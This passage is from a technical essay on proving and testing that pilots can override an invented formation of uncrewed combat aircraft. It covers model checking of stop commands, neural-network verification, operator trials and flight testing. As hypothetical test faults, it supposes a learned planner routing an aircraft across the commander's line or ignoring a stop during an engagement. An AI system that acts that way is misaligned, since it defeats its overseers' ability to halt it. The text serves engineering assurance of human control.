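|M| is the size of the largest "matching", a set of links in which no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. In the invented formation, suppose the fighter has a link to each of the four uncrewed aircraft. All four links start at the fighter, so a matching can contain only one of them, and the formula gives 5 − 1 = 4 inputs. As *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017) summarises their results, the number depends mainly on how many links each node has, and sparse, uneven networks need the most inputs.

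Cowan and colleagues accept the mathematics but object to its assumption that a node's state changes only when something outside the node acts on it. Most real nodes also change by themselves, as the speeds of Two and Three do. The network diagram shows this as a link from each node to itself. These five self-links form a matching of five, so the formula gives one input instead of four. Cowan and colleagues call the conclusion that one input can control almost any network "neither reasonable nor practical", and take it as a reason to distrust this use of the method.

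Changing where the dynamics take place also changes the answer. Gene-regulation networks are among the hardest to control in the model of Liu and colleagues, but *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) finds them particularly easy to control when the dynamics take place on the links. These calculations don't help to decide whether a pilot can stop Three, because they leave out delays, lost messages and who has authority. An engineer needs only a map of the links to check whether a command has a route to Three.

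The definition that bears most directly on an override comes from Ramadge and Wonham, who studied systems that change through separate events, such as "weapon released" or "link lost". A supervisor watches the events and can prevent some of them. Let L be the set of all event sequences the aircraft can produce, K̄ the permitted sequences together with all their beginnings, and Σᵤ the events that the supervisor cannot prevent. The permitted behaviour is controllable if

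K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄

In words, after any permitted beginning, no event that the supervisor cannot prevent may lead outside the permitted behaviour.

A supervisor cannot enforce the rule "no weapon shall strike after the pilot presses the suspend switch" if it allows any releases. It can block a release, but it cannot keep the pilot from pressing the switch or stop a weapon that is already falling. If the pilot presses the switch just after a release, the strike breaks the rule. The designers must either forbid every release or change the rule to "no release after the pilot presses the switch", which a supervisor can enforce.

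The condition thus identifies guarantees that no software could provide. However, a supervisor in the original theory can only prevent events, not force them, so the condition covers vetoes but not commands to act. A stop command is a command to act, because it must make the aircraft promptly change what it is doing.

### A state machine for one aircraft

In the invented model below, Three has six modes. At each half-second step, its software can stay in its current mode or make one of the listed moves, but an engagement can last at most six seconds. Hold and return count as safe states, with weapons blocked.

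| Mode | Moves the software can make | Effect of a stop command |
|---|---|---|
| Transit | Search, return | Hold |
| Search | Transit, track, return | Hold |
| Track | Search, engage, return | Hold |
| Engage | Track | None, because the software discards the command |
| Hold | Return; transit if a person releases the aircraft | Stays in hold |
| Return | None | Stays in return |

The designers made engagements ignore the command because they didn't want to leave a weapon half-released.

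An engineer might try to prove that a safe state is always reachable. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states, this is

AG EF safe

The formula AG EF safe means that at every moment of every possible run (AG), some continuation eventually reaches a safe state (EF). Three has this property, since even from an engagement it can go back to tracking and then return. But it would still have the property if someone disconnected the stop switch, because every working mode can lead to return without a command. A correct proof of the property therefore doesn't show whether the override works.

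The property the pilot needs is

AG (stop → AF≤t safe)

Whenever a stop command arrives, *every* continuation must reach a safe state within t seconds.

A model checker is a program that tests such a property by exploring the model's states. Starting from transit, it lists every state that can come next, then every state that can follow those, until it finds no new ones. For this model it has to record the mode and whether Three has left a stop command unanswered, which gives 12 combinations. The checker reaches only ten of them, because a command no longer counts as unanswered once Three is in hold or return.

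One of the ten is "engage, with a stop command unanswered". From there the checker finds a run that never reaches a safe state, and it prints the steps as a counterexample:

1. Three flies in transit, then searches, tracks and engages.
2. A stop command arrives during the engagement, and the software discards it.
3. Three goes back to tracking, engages again and keeps alternating between the two.

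No value of t makes the property true for this design. The engineer could have the software store the command and obey it when the engagement ends. If the model is also given a counter for the half-second steps, the checker confirms the property for t = 6 but not for t = 0.5, the execution time the latency budget allows. The whole suspension could then take 15.5 seconds instead of 10. A better repair is to let the command interrupt the engagement at any point before the weapon leaves the aircraft. The checker confirms the property for this version at t = 0.5.

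The engineer must also prove that Three stays in a safe state until a named person releases it, because an aircraft that entered hold and resumed its attack a second later would still satisfy the formula.

### Treating the learned planner as arbitrary

The model does not describe how Three's learned planner chooses its next move. The checker tried every move in the table, so the result holds for any planner that can only propose those moves, including a badly trained one or a later version.

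This is an assume-guarantee argument. Engineers write

⟨A⟩ S ⟨G⟩

to mean that S guarantees G if everything around it satisfies the assumption A. Here, S is the hand-written mode logic, G is the stop property and A is the restriction on the planner. A separate proof must show that A is true. Runtime assurance depends on the same division between an untrusted controller and verified software around it.

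Most of the risk lies in A. A planner that can write to the wrong part of the computer's memory might change the mode directly, and one that occupies the processor for two seconds would delay the stop command by as long. The proof therefore also has to cover memory protection and guaranteed processor time. It can't cover the quality of the planner's choices. An arbitrary planner might search the same empty field for an hour or track a civilian mast, and the mode logic would not prevent either.

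### Verifying the network itself

Some properties depend on what a network has learned. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its developers explored replacing a table of advice that took up more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

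Earlier certification work tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. *Reluplex* (2017) explains that these tests cannot prove the networks have no faults, because their inputs vary continuously and the networks could give a wrong answer for an input between any two that were tested.

The networks' activation functions make a proof difficult. ACAS Xu uses the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Once we know which ReLUs pass their input on, the whole network reduces to linear equations. But each network has 300 ReLUs, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations to check. This number grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs, which *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies as the main limit on the approach. The program Reluplex splits a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary,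 and avoids most of these splits altogether.

Researchers used Reluplex to check ten properties. In a little over five hours, it proved that a network advises a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Another property was that, at a large vertical separation and after advice to turn weakly left, the network either repeats that advice or reports no conflict. After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input that violated this property. Simulations had already hinted at the discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. Reluplex proved a third property on 41 of 45 networks in about 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four.

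Some violations are not dangerous. For example, 35 networks violated one property, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are meant to favour the advice they have just given.

Newer tools mostly combine bounds with splitting. For example, an engineer might want to prove that a tiny network computing y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1, never outputs a y above 1.5. Each ReLU can reach 1, so adding their separate bounds gives y ≤ 2, which is too loose to prove the property. The tool then splits the range of x at zero. In each half, one of the ReLUs is always zero, so y ≤ 1 and the property is proved. Large networks need many such splits, so a tool's performance depends on computing tight bounds quickly and choosing good places to split.

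Tools for verifying neural networks compete every year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools on 25 sets of problems. The next year's competition had 13 tools and 30 sets, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

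The table gives the size of some of the 2026 problems and what their models omit.

| Network | Size | Result | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 45 networks of about 13,000 parameters | Three tools solved all 186 problems | Sensor errors, the aircraft's response and the effect of repeated advice |
| Image classifier | 138 million parameters | The best tool proved all 18 properties | Any change to the image other than small changes to pixels |
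| Controller for taxiing aircraft | 203,000 parameters | Nine tools solved all 60 problems | Real camera images, which a second network generates from four numbers |
| Quadrotor controller | 275 parameters | Two tools solved all 80 problems | The true flight dynamics, which a small network approximates |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 parameters | Three tools solved all 12 problems and found violations in six | Any motion that the equations for the vehicle don't describe |

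The quadrotor and certificate problems are closest to what a mission system needs because they include the vehicle's motion as well as the network, but they are by far the smallest. The 138-million-parameter result covers only limited changes to particular images, so it doesn't show that a tool could verify a perception component of that size on Three.

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 properties on two vision transformers, a newer type of image network, though neither had more than 76,000 parameters. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. Nobody produced a counterexample to the 77 properties that α,β-CROWN didn't prove, but the rules penalise a claimed proof only when another tool finds a counterexample, so the competition doesn't establish that ACT's proofs were correct.

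Verification tools also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Most of these cases came from one unfinished tool, whose developer reported a last-minute bug in how it wrote its counterexamples. But α,β-CROWN also made an error, on problems in which its own developers had hidden hard-to-find counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues want tools eventually to supply proofs that can be checked. A certification authority could then run a small, separate checking program instead of trusting the tool. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no incorrect results, but its developers had an AI coding assistant write it in two months, and few authorities would accept its results without a separate check.

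### Finding mode confusion

A pilot can also give the wrong command because they are mistaken about what the aircraft is doing. Engineers can search for such cases by modelling the pilot's belief as a second state machine, which changes with the pilot's actions and with what the display shows. This second machine is the "process model" from STPA, written precisely enough for a computer to explore. The checker runs both machines together and looks for a state in which the next command would have a different effect from the one the pilot expects.

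Suppose the designers give Three two kinds of hold. In a commanded hold, it rejects new tasks until someone releases it. In a lost-link hold, it accepts the next task once the link returns. The fighter displays "HOLD" for both. With seven modes, a link that is up or down, and three possible beliefs ("working", "suspended" and "unknown"), the combined model has at most 42 states. The checker could find this run:

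1. The pilot presses the suspend switch just as the link fails, and every copy of the command is lost.
2. Three's permission expires, and it enters a lost-link hold.
3. The link returns, the display shows "HOLD", and the pilot believes that Three has accepted the suspend command.
4. The ground operator takes over and sends Three a new route, and Three flies it.

No equipment has failed since the link came back, and the pilot has read the display correctly. The designers could make the two holds look different on the display, or have the fighter repeat the suspend command until Three confirms it.

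Matthew Bolton, Ellen Bass and others have extended such models to the operator's task, including slips such as skipping or repeating a step. Including slips quickly enlarges the model. If an operator can do, skip or repeat each of six steps on a checklist, there are 3⁶ = 729 ways through it. The checker finds which of these lead to a hazard, but tests with people are needed to learn how often a busy pilot would make the slip and how long they would take to notice it.

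### Four aircraft and too many states

One aircraft of the formation has 36 combinations of flight mode, link and controller. Recording whether a stop command is unanswered doubles this to 72. A clock that counts tenths of a second up to 10 seconds has 101 values, which brings the total to 7,272. Four aircraft have 7,272⁴ combinations, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁵. This growth is called state explosion. A checker that examined a million combinations per second would need almost 90 years for all of them, and the model does not yet include messages in transit.

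If the four aircraft are identical, it doesn't matter which one is in which state, so the checker can treat the rearrangements as one case. This cuts the search time by a factor of about 24, to less than four years. Counting time in half seconds leaves 21 clock values instead of 101 and cuts the search further, to two and a half days. However, the coarser clock could hide a fault that lasts a tenth of a second, and the checker can't treat rearrangements as one case if the aircraft have different software or duties.

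Dividing the proof reduces the search far more. If each aircraft has its own altitude band, the engineer can prove separately that each one stays in its band, which takes four searches of 1,512 states. Together, these proofs show that no two aircraft collide. The engineer can divide the proof that all four stop on command in the same way. But if Two and Three may leave their bands to avoid each other, the proof for each depends on the proof for the other. To avoid circular reasoning, the engineer must then show that both start safely and that each aircraft's next move is safe given what the other has done so far.

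Some properties can't be split into parts and proved separately. Whether Two and Four leave a gap or cross the commander's line after Three goes home depends on how the group shares out its tasks. Learned components make this harder. An ACAS Xu network advises one aircraft about one intruder, and proving the advice right for each of two aircraft doesn't prove that their turns are compatible. Until 2026, the competition's standard format could not express a question about several networks at once. The new version can, and most of the tools could read most of the problems written in it.

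### From the model to the aircraft

Even a complete proof may not accurately describe the software on the aircraft, because proofs usually use exact numbers and computers round them. Reluplex itself used rounded arithmetic for speed. Its developers measured the accumulated error and restarted the calculation from the original equations when the error grew too large, but they did not claim that this guaranteed a correct answer.

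The same problem remains in 2026. Two computers can run the same network and get slightly different outputs, so when an output is very close to a limit, it may break the limit on one computer and meet it on the other. The competition's organisers fixed the software version and did not penalise output discrepancies of up to 0.0001. That makes the results repeatable but, as they acknowledge, doesn't settle which answer is right in borderline cases. A developer can avoid most borderline cases by proving a slightly stricter limit than the requirement and by verifying the network in the exact form the aircraft's computer runs.

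Larger gaps between the model and the real system come from assumptions that nobody questioned. In 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter lost its link and failed to fly back to its airfield as it was supposed to. A proof from a model that assumed it would return would have wrongly shown that the helicopter was safe.

Engineers can narrow the gap between the model and the real software by generating the flight code from the verified model, although the code generator may also have faults. They can turn each counterexample into a test, such as pressing the stop switch during an engagement, and run it on the real software. They can also compare flight logs with the model. If a log contains even one mode change that the model doesn't allow, the model is wrong, and they have to correct it and repeat the proof.

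## Testing whether operators notice, decide and act in time

A model checker can prove that aircraft Three stops half a second after a stop command arrives, but not that a pilot will send the command in time. The latency budget allows 7 seconds for noticing and deciding, and the developer has to test whether that is enough by putting pilots in front of the display, giving them a fault they don't expect and measuring what they do.

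Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025) point out in a paper on military command that pressing the switch by reflex is not enough either, so the trial has to include occasions when the pilot should leave it alone.

### Designing the trial

Suppose the developer builds a simulator of the fighter's cockpit. Each pilot flies a two-hour patrol with the four uncrewed aircraft, talks to the ground operator and watches for threats. At some point, Three's planner produces a route across the commander's line. The pilots have agreed to take part and know that the researchers are evaluating the mission software, but they don't know that a fault is coming.

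The participants should be ordinary squadron pilots, including some who have recently qualified, rather than the engineers who designed the display, because those engineers already know where to look. EUCAR, the research body of Europe's vehicle makers, asks in its code of practice for automated driving whether the test sample represents future users in characteristics such as age, gender and previous experience (EUCAR, 2022).

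Researchers often recruit the people who are easiest to reach. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) describes a simulator study of how drivers take over from automation. Its 41 participants came from a local university and had an average age of 23. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) reports on 24 people from the student and research community at Delft, and acknowledges that the group's uniformity limits how far the results generalise.

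Van Diggelen and colleagues expect people to predict a system better as they become familiar with it, but EUCAR warns that long use can build excessive trust and erode skills. A team that tests pilots only in the week after their training will miss both effects, so it should test some of them again after several months.

The workload has to be realistic because fatigue and distraction slow people down. A pilot who is only watching four symbols will probably notice a strange route sooner than one who is also avoiding a missile. The link should also be as bad as the engineers expect in use. The simulator can delay position reports, drop some messages and lose the confirmation of a suspend command, so that the pilot must choose between sending it again and calling the ground operator.

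Surprise is the hardest test condition to preserve. In *Standardization-Project Safety requirements for Steer-by-Wire-Steering Systems* (2022), a study for the German car industry's association, VDA, engineers triggered steering failures while people drove on a test track. Each driver experienced only two failures, of different kinds and in random order, because drivers who had experienced several would start to expect the next one. The formation's pilots could likewise face one planner fault and one communication fault, in different parts of the patrol.

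The team can time the pilot's response in three parts.

| Part | Begins when | Ends when | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The warning appears | The pilot's eyes settle on it | Eye tracker |
| Deciding | The pilot's eyes settle on the warning | The pilot's hand starts towards the switch | Video or motion sensor |
| Acting | The hand starts to move | The fighter's computer registers the command | Computer log |

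Timing noticing, deciding and acting separately shows designers what to fix. Operators who are slow to notice need a better warning, those who are slow to decide need better information, and those who are slow to act need a switch that is easier to reach. The point where noticing ends and deciding begins is uncertain, because a pilot can look straight at a warning without taking it in. Replaying the recording and asking the pilot what they understood at each moment helps find such cases.

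An average response time doesn't show how many responses are late. Suppose noticing and deciding together take a median of 3 seconds and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a spread parameter of 0.4. The average is then about 3.3 seconds, less than half the 7 seconds allowed. But 1.7% of responses take longer than 7 seconds, nearly three times the 0.6% that the requirement allows the pilot.

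### What to measure

The main result is the share of faults in which the pilot makes the correct intervention within the time limit. Suspending the wrong aircraft counts as a failure, however quickly the pilot does it. So does pressing the right switch, if the pilot's account afterwards shows that they misunderstood the fault.

This share means little without the number of false interventions, because a pilot who suspends the group at every change of route will catch every fault. The number of false interventions depends on how often real faults occur. Suppose a pilot stops 95% of faulty routes and 5% of sound ones. In a trial where half of 1,000 routes are faulty, the pilot makes 475 correct interventions and 25 false ones. If only 1% are faulty, which may be closer to real operations, the same pilot makes about 10 correct interventions and 50 false ones. Most of the patrol should therefore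 contain no faults, even though this makes each trial long and expensive.

Measuring workload shows how much attention the pilot has left for other tasks. Pilots can rate their workload themselves, and the team can measure how well they keep up with a side task such as answering radio calls. Two displays may produce the same share of timely interventions, but one may leave the pilot too busy to fly the fighter properly.

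Testers need to check pilots' impressions of control against what the pilots did. The Delft researchers compared drivers' survey answers about control with measurements of their driving. This kind of comparison can reveal a false sense of security in pilots who feel in control but respond late. It can also identify pilots who respond well but feel helpless, and who may switch the automation off.

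The team also needs to know whether pilots can predict what the aircraft will do after an intervention. It can freeze the simulator just after the pilot presses the switch, blank the screens and ask where each aircraft will be in 20 seconds. Shinde and colleagues propose testing how well road users anticipate an automated vehicle's movements, and note that an observer usually has several possible manoeuvres in mind. The pilot could therefore answer with probabilities, such as 80% that Three will circle and 20% that it will fly home. Armies use a similar check for people, the "back briefing" described by Madison and colleagues, in which subordinates explain to the commander in detail how they will carry out an order.

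The recording has to continue until the aircraft settles, because an intervention can fail after the operator has acted. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) cites the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. On both aircraft, the pilots noticed the problem and struggled to pull the nose up, but software acting on a wrong reading kept pushing it down.

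### Twenty drivers out of twenty

Carmakers use ISO 26262, which puts an event in controllability class C2 if more than 85% of average drivers can usually prevent the harm, and in C1 if more than 99% can. Under ACEA's *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (2009), the European code for driver assistance systems, the final proof of controllability can come from a panel of experts, a test with "naive subjects" (ordinary drivers), or a direct recommendation from the development team.

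For the test with drivers, the code asks for 20 successes in 20 valid trials, and carmakers take this to show 85% controllability. ISO 26262 repeats the code's own wording, which is more modest: 20 valid data sets per scenario can supply "a basic indication of validity". The zero-failure formula gives the exact figure. The lowest success rate R that is compatible with 20 successes at 95% confidence satisfies

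R²⁰ = 0.05

so R is about 0.861, or 86%. *How Many Participants Are Required for Validation of Automated Vehicle Interfaces* (2021), a BMW paper, finds that 19 out of 19 already supports 85%. It suggests that ISO chose 20 because it assumed a two-tailed test, but this is doubtful, since a test that puts 2.5% in each tail would need 23.

A test that allows failures needs more drivers. Supporting the claim that 85% of drivers can control the event takes 30 drivers if one may fail and 40 if two may. The BMW paper recommends planning for 59 drivers, of whom four may fail, because a participant can fail for reasons that have little to do with the system. A good design is also much more likely to pass the larger test. If 95% of all drivers can control the event, the system has an 83% chance of passing with at most four failures among 59 drivers, but only a 36% chance of passing if all 20 drivers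 in a smaller test must succeed.

A high success rate in a test sample may support only a lower rate in the population. US guidelines on driver distraction, for example, accept an interface if 21 of 24 participants meet the criterion. That is 87.5% of the sample, but according to the BMW paper it supports a success rate of only about 70% in the population.

The criteria for a valid data set need to be set before the trial. Otherwise a team could discard a failure because the driver "wasn't concentrating", although lapses of concentration are part of what the trial should measure. The VDA study set its criteria beforehand and invited 28 drivers for each of six cars to be sure of 20 valid data sets. A combination of car and fault failed if even one driver left the lane. The trial was meant to check faults that experts had placed in C0, the easiest class to control. But 20 results without a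 failure only support the claim that at least about 86% of drivers can control the fault, which isn't enough to distinguish C0 from C2.

The rule is far too weak for the formation. Twenty successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 13.9%, but the requirement allows the pilot to fail at most 0.6% of the time.

### Why ten pilots can't replace three hundred

Showing 0.994 for the pilot takes 498 independent trials without a failure. Repeated trials with the same few pilots are not independent, because pilots differ from one another. Suppose 5% of pilots confuse the warning symbol with another one and never respond to it. A team that recruits ten pilots has a 60% chance of including none of them. It could then run 30 trials with each pilot, record 300 successes and claim 0.99, even though the success rate across all pilots is at most 0.95.

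Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of trials:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of trials, m is the number per pilot and ρ measures how alike one pilot's results are. If ρ is 0, repeated trials with the same pilot count as much as trials with new pilots, and if it is 1, all of a pilot's trials together count as one. With 300 trials, 30 per pilot and a ρ of only 0.1, the effective number is about 77. If no trial fails, that supports a success rate of about 96% instead of 99%. The estimate is rough because results without failures provide no data for calculating ρ.

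Pilots also learn what to expect from repeated runs, so the team should report each pilot's first encounter with a fault separately. The later runs are still useful for comparing two displays, since each pilot can try both.

Few programmes can recruit 498 pilots for an experiment. The BMW paper describes studies with more than 100 participants as impossible in practice and recommends expert assessment for the highest levels of controllability. An air force has another option because its pilots already train in simulators. If it put one unannounced fault into each pilot's routine training, it could record several hundred first encounters with a fault over a few years. Until those results are available, the developer should claim only what the smaller sample supports and have the on-board monitor handle the cases where a missed intervention would have the worst consequences.

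### One person, many vehicles

The pilot in the formation has four uncrewed aircraft to watch. Researchers estimate how many vehicles one person can handle with a quantity called fan-out, which Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich introduced in 2003. A common version is

FO = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long it then needs attention. If each aircraft can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of the pilot's time, the fan-out is 60/15 + 1 = 5, which is enough for the formation.

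Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell argued in 2008 that this formula overestimates fan-out because it leaves out the time vehicles wait while the operator is busy or working out what is going on. Adding this waiting time to IT lowered their estimates by up to 67%. If each aircraft in the example waits 10 seconds, the fan-out drops to 3.4, so four aircraft are too many for one operator.

A correct fan-out doesn't show that an override will be in time, because it describes an average load and two aircraft can need help at once. If the pilot spends 15 seconds on aircraft Two before turning to aircraft Three, the 10-second limit for Three has already passed. A single switch that suspends all four aircraft avoids this delay, although the pilot still has to notice the second problem.

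In an experiment published in 2007, Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain directly tested how many missiles one operator can supervise. 42 US Navy personnel each supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirected them to new targets. Performance and situational awareness were significantly worse with 16. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance declines once an operator is busy more than 70% of the time.

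OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, later enabled one operator to supervise many more robots by changing what the operator controls. It held field exercises with ground and air robots at Army urban training sites until 2021. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) analysed data from twelve shifts in the final exercise and concluded that one person can deploy and supervise a swarm of 100 robots. According to Oregon State University, where Adams works, commanders selected a "play" for the swarm and made small adjustments, as a quarterback does in American football, rather than steering individual vehicles.

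The team estimated each commander's workload from five components, including cognitive, speech and physical load. IEEE Spectrum reports that commanders in one demanding multiday exercise were overloaded only 3% of the time. Adams says in Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that commanders often crossed the overload threshold, but "just for a few minutes at a time", and still completed their missions.

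This evidence from real vehicles outdoors is impressive on workload but much weaker on override. Three percent of a three-hour shift is more than five minutes, long enough for an urgent fault to come and go many times. A swarm can also complete its mission even if one robot has gone somewhere it shouldn't. To show that a commander can stop that robot in time, a test would need to introduce unannounced faults in single vehicles and time the commander's response.

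The operator of a swarm can also intervene too soon. A swarm sometimes does better if the operator leaves it alone for a while, an effect researchers call "neglect benevolence". The swarm's members adjust to one another gradually, and a new command can arrive when they are in an arrangement from which the new goal takes longer to reach. In 2015, Sasanka Nagavalli and colleagues asked people to choose when to switch a simulated swarm from one shape to another. The best moment was not always the earliest. Participants learned to choose times close to the best one, and did better when the display showed the quantities on which the swarm's members were converging.

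Suppose aircraft Two and Three are exchanging altitudes when the pilot suspends the group. If both level off immediately, they may end up circling at the same height. Waiting ten seconds would have been better, but a pilot in an emergency can't be expected to work that out, so the aircraft should finish or reverse the exchange before they circle. If the team scored only how fast the pilot responded, it would count this intervention as a success. The team therefore has to test interventions at bad moments and score what happens to the whole group.

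### The Patriot losses of 2003

Operators can also fail even when they have the time and authority to prevent harm. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew interrogated the aircraft electronically and received no reply identifying it as friendly. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

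The crew could have prevented the loss by holding fire. The board thought the system would probably then have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew's training had concentrated on recognising general threats, not on spotting false alarms. The battery was also operating without its normal communications, so the crew could not check the system's classification against a wider picture of the airspace.

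On 2 April 2003, a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In a 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that operators were trained to trust the software. It called for more operator involvement and control. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Army's response to Patriot's friendly-fire shootdowns, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that crews drilled in routine procedures lacked the expertise to supervise the automation effectively.

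In the Tornado case, the missing reply agreed with the wrong label, and the board listed several other contributing factors, so the losses do not prove that crews obey a computer whatever the evidence. The crew's minute was more than eight times as long as the formation's pilot has to notice and decide. More time would have helped only if the crew had used it to wait or had found independent information. An operator trial should therefore include a confident but wrong label at a moment when the pilot can't reach anyone who knows it is wrong.

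### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in 1999 with students who monitored gauges in a simulated flight. Some students had a computer aid that missed certain events, although the gauges still showed them. Students with the aid responded to 59% of those events, compared with 97% for students without it.

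People also give up correct judgements when a machine disagrees with them. In two experiments that Colin Holbrook and colleagues published in 2024, more than 500 people decided whether a simulated drone should fire at targets they had briefly seen. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their minds. When it disagreed, they reversed their decision more often than not. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

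Professional training doesn't remove the problem. In a randomised trial released in 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians, all trained in using AI, diagnostic advice from a language model. For half of the physicians, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. That group scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the group given error-free advice.

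None of these participants was a military crew using its own equipment. The drone experiment is the closest in subject, but its participants had no military task at stake and no training on the system. Still, all three results agree, and the developer can't assume that pilots will be an exception. So the trial has to include wrong advice and measure how often pilots reject it.

### Whether explanations help

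Suppose Three's display showed why the planner wants to avoid the radar mast. *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (Hagos, El Alami and Rawat, 2024) recommends explainable AI to make military systems more transparent and support better decisions. This is plausible, since a pilot who sees the planner's reason may notice that it is wrong.

In a 2016 experiment by Joseph Mercado and colleagues, participants directed several uncrewed vehicles while a software agent recommended plans. The agent's first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions. Participants made better decisions when the display also showed the agent's reasoning and its uncertainty about the outcome, and their workload and response times did not increase.

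In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, participants judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct, so a fluent explanation can persuade people without giving them a way to check it.

The two findings may be compatible. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported that, in maze experiments, explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the task unaided. On this account, the pilot would gain little from the line "air-defence radar, confidence 94%". A camera image of the mast beside the note "no radar signal detected" would be more useful, because the pilot can see the conflict at a glance. However, the pilot has only 7 seconds, and most of these experiments allowed longer.

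An overall score can hide the harm an explanation does. Suppose the planner is right 90% of the time, with these invented acceptance rates:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals accepted | 85% | 95% |
| Faulty proposals accepted | 40% | 60% |
| Correct decisions overall | 82.5% | 89.5% |

The explanation improves the pilots' decisions overall, but they let through 50% more faulty proposals. A team testing the override should judge the explanation by the middle row.

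### From the simulator to combat

A simulator is the only place where a team can safely give many pilots the same dangerous fault, and it is useful for comparing designs. If pilots respond two seconds sooner with one warning than with another under identical conditions, they will probably also respond sooner with it in flight, though perhaps by less.

Failures in a simulator are also more informative than successes. If rested pilots in a quiet building can't find the suspend switch in time, frightened pilots who have slept badly for a week probably won't do better. But pilots who succeed in the simulator may still fail in combat. They know that nobody will die and that someone is watching them, even when the fault is unannounced. A simulator on the ground also can't reproduce the kind of sustained acceleration that made the F-16 student over Arizona pass out.

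The engineers also choose the faults, so the trial measures only how pilots respond to failures that somebody has already imagined. An enemy will look for others and may time them for the pilot's busiest moment. Flight demonstrations can add real motion and radio links, but with far fewer pilots and milder faults. The developer should therefore report the pilots, workload, faults and link conditions behind a result such as 59 successes in 59 trials, and should not present that result as a success rate for combat.

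## Testing overrides in simulation and in flight

A cockpit simulator tests the pilot, but the aircraft that respond to its suspend switch are computer models, so test teams eventually have to try the switch with real aircraft in flight. Flying is expensive and a failed override can destroy an aircraft, so they start entirely in software and replace the simulated parts with real ones a few at a time.

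### From software to the full formation

| Step | What is real | Override faults it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | The mission software | A command ignored in one flight mode; aircraft that turn into each other after a suspension | Delays in the flight computer, radio and control surfaces |
| Hardware in the loop | The software, flight computer, command receiver and switch, fed with simulated sensor data | An overloaded processor; a backup autopilot that starts too slowly | Antenna positions, vibration, the air itself |
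| Mixed live and simulated | One or two aircraft in flight, with the others simulated | Real radio delays; a turn wider than predicted | Interference between aircraft when only one of them is real |
| Surrogate aircraft | The learned software, on a different aircraft that is cheaper or has a pilot aboard | Strange commands from the learned software in real flight | Faults in the mission aircraft's own autopilot, receiver and control surfaces |
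| Full formation | Everything except the enemy | Late or conflicting responses across the group | Rare faults, and any case too dangerous to fly |

If aircraft Three's antenna were under its fuselage, the aircraft's body would block the signal whenever Three banked towards the fighter. Neither the software simulation nor the laboratory bench would show this. A flight with a hard turn would, unless the team flew a surrogate with its antenna on top.

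Changing one part at a time also helps to locate a fault. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a small interceptor aircraft whose learned controller did badly in its first flights. The cause could have been the controller or the perception system that located the target. The researchers replaced the real target with a virtual one at a known position, and the controller could then intercept it. They flew six runs against a stationary virtual target and eight against a moving one. In one run, the throttle dropped as soon as the learned controller took over and recovered 0.7 seconds later. A test that checked only for interception would have missed this small fault in the transfer of control.

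### Breaking things on purpose

An override matters most when something else has gone wrong, and a test in which everything works doesn't cover that case. In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause faults and watch how the system responds. They might freeze Three's position sensor, stop the planner in the middle of a calculation, or make it command the same steep turn fifty times a second.

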